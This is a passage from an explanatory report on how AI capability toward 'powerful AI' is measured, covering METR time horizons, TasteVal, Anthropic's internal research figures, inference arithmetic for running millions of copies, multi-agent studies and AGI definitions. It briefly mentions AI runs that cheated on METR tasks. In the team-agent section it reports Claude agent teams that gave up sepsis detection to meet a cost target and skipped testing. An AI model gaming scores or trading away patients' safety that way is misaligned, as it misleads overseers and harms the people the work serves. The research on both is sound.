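The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the "50% time horizon", which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that a given model has a 50% chance of completing. Forecasters rely on it heavily. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

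METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains a method that starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Understanding AI describes one of them, which is to speed up a Python tool for testing stock trades by rewriting part of it for graphics chips. The task takes human programmers about eight hours.

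METR gets figures like that by paying professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which reduces the influence of very slow ones. (For times of 4 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is 6 hours and the ordinary average is 6.5.) Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

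The AI then makes six attempts at each task, or about a thousand runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated to get its score. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%.

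Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. METR's curve uses the logarithm of task length, so the odds of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours are (16/*t*) raised to some power *k*. At 3 hours, an 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (16/3) to the power *k* must equal 4, which makes *k* about 0.83 and determines the rest of the curve.

| Time a human needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
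|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 0.47 | 32% |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 0.15 | 13% |

A model with a "16-hour horizon" would fail at about two out of three tasks that take a person a week. To succeed at 80% of them, it would need a 50% horizon of about 213 hours, almost four doublings longer, if the slope of the curve stayed the same. The curve also implies that the 16-hour model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

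Repeated attempts help a model less than they would if its failures were random. METR found that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a third of the tasks out of reach, more attempts could not raise its success rate much past two-thirds. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success.

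### Measurements up to November 2026

In March 2024 the best Claude model could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That task length has since doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could handle tasks that take a person about five hours.

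Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide range to METR having few very long tasks, and only guesses of how long many of those take people. The model also succeeded at most of them, which makes it hard to tell how long a task it could handle. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March considered that much too low.

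When METR released its enlarged set of tasks in January (METR, 2026), it said that few of them were beyond the newest models. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". A claim that a later model has a 100-hour horizon on those tasks is therefore an extrapolation, even if the number is precise.

ErnestScribbler (2026), an outside researcher, reran the analysis of the shorter horizons in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If the human times were systematically off by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting Opus 4.6 anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. METR's average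 also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, so a task that most programmers fail can look short because the few who succeeded were quick. Accounting for the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

METR mentions a bias in the other direction. Its contractors start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knew the project would finish sooner. A task that METR counts as two days may take that employee one day, and Amodei's "smart employee" sounds more like someone who already knows the project.

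Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming, as METR does, that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons up to 2025 may reflect how little difficulty rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time in close to the straight line METR assumes.

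METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. It adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's summary of the results, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

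### Whether task length is a good proxy for research

A month of research has much in common with METR's longer tasks. METR counts a task as long only if people couldn't easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Its typical example of a long task is fixing a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. An AI that can do this can follow a plan, keep track of its results and recover from mistakes, all of which research requires.

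Evidence from outside METR's tasks also supports the proxy. In its Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differed. When engineers gave AI agents very well-specified projects that would take humans weeks or months, such as writing a web browser, the agents did better than their measured horizons suggested.

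But METR's tasks are much tidier than most work. The instructions contain everything the AI needs to know, so METR never tests whether it would recognize a vague request and ask for clarification, which is the part of Amodei's definition that most resembles employment. METR acknowledges that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

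Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference by comparing the length of research tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google with the length that METR's trend would predict. At 80% success, the predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam made the predictions by converting scores on a general index of AI ability into METR horizons, so the conversion may account for some of the difference. If real-world horizons were growing as fast as METR's, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of only about 20 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If that continues, METR's chart will be a poor guide to when AI can do research alone.

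The research institute Epoch AI ran a test that comes closer to Amodei's wording, using the kind of remote office work that his definition describes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability. Other employers may have different standards, but the models tested were among the best available.

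Task length also doesn't measure how quickly the worker finds out about mistakes. A programmer can run tests every few minutes during a 40-hour task, but someone who spends 40 hours designing a survey may learn only months later that the main question was ambiguous.

### Choosing experiments: TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests part of what METR's tasks leave out. AI researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick interesting problems, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* supplies the problem and tests the other two skills.

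It has eight tasks in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that nobody can train on them, but they published a similar task they didn't use. Its goal is to select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on the selection predicts other text as well as possible. The raw text is full of spam, menus and cookie notices, and there is over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu.

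Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two AI agents to separate taste from programming skill. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia AI chip) and reports the results. The model under test then decides what to try next. It can use up to 40 hours of chip time over at most 120 hours of elapsed time. It sees its score on one dataset, but its final result depends on another that it never sees.

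The 24 human experts worked under the same limits and used the same coding agent. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had research experience related to their task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and barred them from using AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

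The main measure compares the chip time that the best human expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and results varied enormously between them. The best models' multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

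An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn assume a salary of $119 an hour, which implies that the expert worked for about 75 hours, or nearly two weeks. A laboratory could buy about 32 attempts by the model for the price of one by an expert. METR (2026) has proposed a measure based on this kind of comparison, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which humans become better value than AI agents.

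Experts were still better at recognizing when a result was just chance. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, and seldom abandoned an idea partway through unless the code had a bug. These habits did little harm in a 40-hour project with a reliable score, but in a two-year project they could lead a whole team to pursue an effect that doesn't exist.

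The models did worse when goals were vague. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model didn't know how its work would be scored and got no scores along the way. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried these versions and might also have done worse on them, so the figures don't show how the models compare with people when goals are vague. Both models' multipliers fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign that newer models cope better or worse with vague goals.

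None of the models invented anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' chosen submissions, and the main ingredients of each were already in the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs contained no inventions either. But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known methods, and 8% changed the structure of a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to produce results. TasteVal therefore can't show whether AI would invent something where a human would have.

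The tasks also have unusually fast feedback, since scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. With slower feedback, a model would have to predict more results instead of checking them. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested this ability to predict results by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed about half the gap between a crude guess (that the score would be the same as last time) and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

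### How much research Claude leads at Anthropic

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work Claude led, so the figure measures delegation rather than work Claude did alone.

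Using Claude to rate Claude is a weakness, though a steady bias couldn't explain a rise from 1% to 26% in six months. The choice of measure is a more serious problem. Before Anthropic published its estimate, a reader of the blog run by the AI safety organization Redwood Research objected to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs", because AI changes what work a company does. Suppose that people lead 100 projects, and that Claude then starts 35 small ones that nobody would have bothered with otherwise. Claude now leads 26% of the projects, but people still lead 100, and the company may have learned very little from Claude's projects.

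Anthropic's figures on code have the same drawback. In June 2026 the company reported that Claude wrote 80% of its code. By September the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which cites the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. One guess, in an earlier post on the Redwood Research blog, was that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. When Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code per person, however, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that standard economic assumptions implied that productivity had more than doubled.

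METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the pace of progress instead. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks going through internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the speedup. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

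A doubling of the pace is large, but nowhere near 45. Most of it came from AI helping researchers. Globaia reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports one direct test of research judgment. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, the company showed Claude real research sessions up to the point where a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and asked for the next step. Opus 4.5 suggested a better step than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time by April 2026. The test favors the AI because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and a fair comparison would also include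 moments when the researcher was right. Even with this advantage, more than a third of Mythos Preview's suggestions were no better than the researcher's.

Choosing which problem to work on is a bigger decision than choosing the next step, and the evidence on how well models do it is thinner and less favorable. Anthropic cautioned in June that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI ability, which begins with deciding what is worth measuring. METR's staff, who design such tests themselves, considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models may not improve quickly with practice, since it can take years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing.

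Read literally, Amodei's autonomy property doesn't require an AI to choose its own problems, because people give it its tasks. By December 2026, AI could do many well-specified software tasks that take people days, and some that take them weeks, but it still fell short of a good employee at ordinary office research. An AI could close that gap and satisfy Amodei's wording without choosing a problem itself. His "virtual biologist" would have to choose problems, unless people could supply them fast enough to keep millions of copies busy.

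## Millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed

Amodei's figure of millions of copies comes from arithmetic about the chips used to train the model. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter, meaning each weight the model uses to process a given token. Training takes about three times as much computation per token, because the chips must also work out how to adjust the weights. A developer wants to train on trillions of tokens in a few months, so it needs a cluster that can handle millions of them per second. After training, the same cluster can write tens of millions of tokens per second, enough to run a great many copies.

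To find out how many, divide the cluster's computing rate by the computation each token takes, and divide the result by the number of tokens each copy writes per second:

*copies = operations per second ÷ operations per token ÷ tokens per second per copy*

Suppose that a training run takes 5×10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run of known size as of mid-2026. If the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster performs about 5.8×10¹⁹ operations per second. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs 10¹² operations per token, so the cluster can generate about 58 million tokens per second. That is enough to run about 1.2 million copies at 50 tokens per second each.

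Many copies can share one set of weights. A group of chips holds the weights and uses them to extend hundreds of texts at once, with each text written by a different copy.

### What changes the number

A given cluster can run a tenth as many copies of a model that needs ten times as much computation per token. Developers train larger models on larger clusters, which offsets some of this reduction.

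Chips also do less useful arithmetic when they run a model than when they train one. During training, they process long stretches of existing text in parallel. When a model writes, it must finish each token before starting the next, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes that a company's chips average 30% of their rated speed. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for running models. But developers often run models at lower precision than they train them, which speeds them up because chips calculate faster with numbers stored in fewer bits.

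Long contexts reduce the number of copies most. For each new token, the chips must also fetch a stored record of everything already in the copy's context. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second. With 25,000 tokens the figure falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000 to 500 million, a fortieth of the first figure. A chatbot answering a short question avoids most of this slowdown, but a copy two weeks into a research project has a lot to keep in context. It could work from summaries of its earlier notes, but these might leave out a detail it needs later.

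| Change to the illustrative example | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million |
| 100 to 600 billion operations per token, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 | 1.9 to 12 million |
| Ten times as much computation per token | 120,000 |
| Chips at 5% of rated speed, after 30% in training | 190,000 |
| Contexts of 128,000 tokens instead of 8,000, with the same fortyfold drop | 29,000 |

Each row changes only one assumption, but the effects multiply when several change together. If the model is very large and its contexts are long, the cluster could run only a few thousand copies.

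The developer can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. Chips can fetch the weights once and use them for the next token of each text in a batch. A bigger batch reduces the chip time per token, until the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. By Erdil's formula, an H100 with weights stored in 8 bits reaches that point at about 275 texts. To make each copy faster, the developer can spread the weights over more chips so that each has less to fetch. But the chips then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer of the model, and beyond a certain number of chips these exchanges add more time than the reduced fetching saves. Erdil concludes that a model has a maximum speed on given hardware, however much the developer is willing to pay.

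AI 2027 gives the example of 1,000 hypothetical 2027 chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output by a factor of about 15. Anthropic's customers can already make a milder version of this tradeoff. Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price per token, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. At full speed, a copy in that mode costs five times as much per minute, so a fixed budget pays for a fifth as many copies.

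### Estimates of the AI workforce

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It divided the roughly 19 trillion tokens per day that it thought GPT-5 was generating by the number of tokens that would match a human's working day. The second number is hard to choose. People think at about 380 words per minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours and implies 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

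Another method compares the chips with the human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same hardware supports only about 100,000 workers. But nobody knows the brain's computing rate with any precision, and a model doesn't have to work the way a brain does.

A personal blog post, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), estimated 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world in early 2026. One of its methods divides the revenue of AI providers, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of an AI worker who writes 57.6 million tokens a month. This method measures how much AI work customers were paying for, which may be much less than the chips could do. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would run 300,000 copies in early 2027 on the 6% of its computing power set aside for automated research. At that rate, all of its computing power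 could run about 5 million.

A calculation based on OpenAI's hardware gives a similar figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 10% of that rate, the chips could run 6.7 million copies of the model in the illustrative example, but only if OpenAI stopped training models, doing research and serving customers. "Millions" was therefore a reasonable number for a large company's whole fleet by the end of 2025, at least with short contexts. Amodei's definition is stricter because it includes only the resources used to train the model.

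### The speed of one copy

In a footnote, Amodei supports the claim of 10 to 100 times human speed by noting that AI systems in 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. A person reading 250 words per minute needs two minutes for a 500-word page, so the AI was about 60 times as fast. Typing that page at 40 words per minute takes over twelve minutes, even without pausing to think, so the AI was almost 40 times as fast at writing. Both figures are within his range.

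He added that larger models slow AI down while better chips speed it up, and that the two effects had roughly canceled out. This was still the case in May 2026. A page in 20 seconds is about 33 tokens per second, and Epoch AI found that month that GPT-5.5 ran at 30 to 35 tokens per second, Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60.

Human thought at 380 words per minute is about 8 tokens per second, so the three models were only four to seven times as fast. This is the fairer comparison for a scientist, who spends more time thinking than typing. Also, much of a modern model's output is reasoning that it must finish before answering.

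Special hardware can come close to the top of Amodei's range. Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a dinner plate, runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, about 90 times the speed of human thought. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, says the extra speed does not reduce quality. OpenAI at first offered the service only to selected customers. According to AI 2027, a Cerebras chip costs $2 to $3 million and has 44 gigabytes of memory, so a large model needs many of them.

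A model that generates text quickly can still take longer than a person to finish a task. At 50 tokens per second, GPT-5 would need between 33 minutes and five and a half hours to write the 100,000 to a million tokens it used on a task that takes a person an hour, making it anywhere from nearly twice as fast as a person to more than five times slower. Later models may need fewer tokens, and they can split some jobs among several copies. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* now compares models by minutes per task, which is a better measure of working speed than tokens per second. Its quickest models are GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra at low reasoning settings, while its most intelligent is Claude Fable 5.2 at the highest settings.

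The number of copies also trades off against their speed, because both depend on the same chips. The cluster in the illustrative example could run about 690,000 copies at ten times the speed of human thought, but only 69,000 at a hundred times, even if running them faster caused no loss of efficiency. The country in Amodei's January 2026 thought experiment, with 50 million members at ten times human speed, would need to generate 4.2 billion tokens per second. That is about twelve times what OpenAI's fleet could generate in the estimate above. The fleet had quadrupled in each of the two preceding years, and at that rate it would be large enough in late 2027, about when the thought experiment is set.

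### Shared knowledge and shared mistakes

Copies of one model have the same weights, unlike a million human scientists, who have all had different educations. The copies therefore know the same things, tend to find the same ideas promising, and overlook the same possibilities, so some of their work will be redundant.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measures the redundancy with a formula that statisticians use for correlated samples. If the answers of *N* agents have an average correlation *ρ*, the agents provide as much evidence as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents. With *ρ* = 0.01, a million copies count as about 100 independent agents, and adding more copies hardly changes this. Even with *ρ* = 0.001, a million copies count as only about a thousand.

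The measured correlations are much higher. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 copies of a small open model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After this, 30 copies gave about as much variety as 1.2 independent agents on difficult multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on word problems. The figure for word problems was about 6 when copies reconsidered without seeing anyone else's answer, so reading one another's answers had made them more alike. In the simulated markets of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the effective number of forecasters stayed near 1.4 whether there were 5 copies or 40, and accuracy didn't improve. Combining different model families helped in both studies. In the simulated markets, the correlation was about 0.70 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models.

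These results probably exaggerate the problem for research. Most of the models were small, and agents that choose from four possible answers can't differ much. They will also agree whenever they are all correct. Most importantly, every agent was answering the same question. A thousand copies analyzing a thousand different proteins wouldn't duplicate each other's work, even if they thought alike. Overlap matters most when the copies have to decide what to work on.

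Two experiments show how that can go wrong. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents received the same warning about other drivers. More than half of the 240 people managed an average journey of under an hour, but none of the agents did, because they all reacted the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) suggests a remedy. Groups of nine agents with the same information had up to eight jobs to complete. Groups running OpenAI's Sol completed 6 on average. When each agent also received a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine received the same number, it fell to 5.12. The different numbers let otherwise identical agents make different choices. Gemini improved even more, while Claude Haiku made the same choice every time.

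A developer could do something similar in research by giving each copy a different hypothesis or set of papers to start from. Human scientists are not fully independent either. They follow fashions, and they sometimes reach the same idea separately, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection.

### Agents in teams

Even if their ideas differ, the copies have to combine their work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that ran the same Claude model. A manager divided a programming job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message one another. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No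 program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

Teams sacrificed patients much more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only 5 with the older Opus 4.1. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second job, which set a news recommender's page views against the misinformation it spread, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

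Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI search the transcripts for diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap for the sepsis program, but much less of the gap for the news recommender. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable fix was for the manager to write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code.

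The teams' programs also cost less per patient, so the results reflect the agents' priorities more than their capacity for work. But the same habit would damage research, where eight sound pieces of work can lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody checks how they fit together.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different person, with a single coordinator that handled everyone's requests, across 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. When the teams could not communicate, they achieved 7%. Larger teams also had more idle members. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

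Agents sometimes did worse when they could message each other. In a simulated clinic where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when they could share only the calendar and patient notes, and 70% when they could also send messages.

Better organization closed most of these gaps. Teams serving four or eight researchers beat the coordinator when they had a leader told to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. Copies working on one research program would also have less reason to compete than agents serving different people. But the coordinator did well partly because it could keep every request in a single context, which would be impossible with a million agents.

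### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort is the best evidence that a very large team of AI agents can do something remarkable. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time, and the effort produced some 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, each wrote an average of 41 tokens per second and sent a message about every 20 minutes. One person thinking at 380 words per minute would need about 2,200 working years to get through all 130 billion tokens.

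OpenAI's staff encouraged the agents to try a variety of approaches, and asked some groups to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in roughly 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. When a better-trained version of the model became available partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

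A human institute could not get ten thousand mathematicians to all abandon their own problems at a day's notice, or replace them with more capable versions of themselves in the middle of a project. Copies of an AI need no hiring or training, and they have no careers to protect. A developer could even duplicate a copy that has spent a week studying a problem, so that a thousand others start with the same understanding. Epoch AI argues that if millions of copies learned from their work and pooled what they learned, AI could acquire missing skills much faster than people do.

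Pooling what the copies discover would be difficult. They share what the model learned in training, but a copy's new discoveries stay in its own context until it tells the others. Suppose that each of a million copies writes a one-page report. At two seconds per page, a copy would need 23 days to read them all, and a context of a million tokens would hold only about 1,500 of them. The copies would therefore need managers and summaries, and would lose information as large human organizations do. Paliskara and colleagues also cite research in which a single agent often matched a team of identical ones, and coordination made agents less accurate at tasks whose steps must be done in order.

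Navier–Stokes was unusually well suited to many agents working at once, because only one group had to succeed and a computer could check the proof. In biology, many attempts would have to wait for an experiment. OpenAI also didn't report how long 1,000 agents would have taken. If they had needed 100 hours, compared with 88 for all 10,000, the other 9,000 would have saved only 12 hours.

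## How powerful AI differs from AGI, transformative AI and automated science

Few other definitions of advanced AI specify how many copies run or how fast they work. Most compare a single system with some kind of person, while others concern how much of the economy's work AI could do or how much it changes the world. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, noted in Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* that others might call Amodei's powerful AI "artificial general intelligence" or even "artificial superintelligence". Either name can be right, depending on the definition.

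### What people mean by AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company didn't specify which humans, so the AI might have to beat an average accountant or the best one. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. The Daily Star column *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* also asks whether anyone could measure such performance before the AI is used in the real economy, and legal or ethical concerns might delay that use.

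OpenAI's leaders have become less attached to the term AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. He and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that means when the time came.

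In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) rate AI on a scale rather than against a single threshold. They compare its performance on most non-physical tasks with that of adults who have the relevant skill (for written English, only literate and fluent adults). An Emerging AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person. A Competent AGI reaches the median of skilled adults, an Expert AGI the 90th percentile, and an Exceptional AGI the 99th. A Superhuman system, which they also call artificial superintelligence (ASI), outperforms everyone. They think Exceptional is the closest match for AGI in OpenAI's charter, and Competent for many other definitions. They also doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

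Nobel laureates are usually well above the 99th percentile. A field with 10,000 specialists has about 100 people above that percentile, and very few of them will ever win the prize. Amodei also requires powerful AI to exceed the most capable humans at remote work, which corresponds to the Superhuman level. Taken literally, his definition therefore describes ASI on DeepMind's scale, even though he offers "powerful AI" as a substitute for "AGI".

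Hendrycks, Song and colleagues set a much lower standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They score an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and an AGI scores 100%. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of research on mental tests. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

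Because each ability has a maximum score, brilliance in one can't make up for a gap in another. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics a year before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, and the models that solved them can't score any higher. The scale is useful for finding weaknesses, but a laureate and a strong student can get the same score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper from Google, takes a similar approach and lists the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

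Other writers use "AGI" for far more capable systems, or far less capable ones. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for a system that does essentially every cognitive task at least as well as the top human experts, which no single human can do. METR's *AGI* uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the time were already AGI because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks.

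### Transformative AI and automated science

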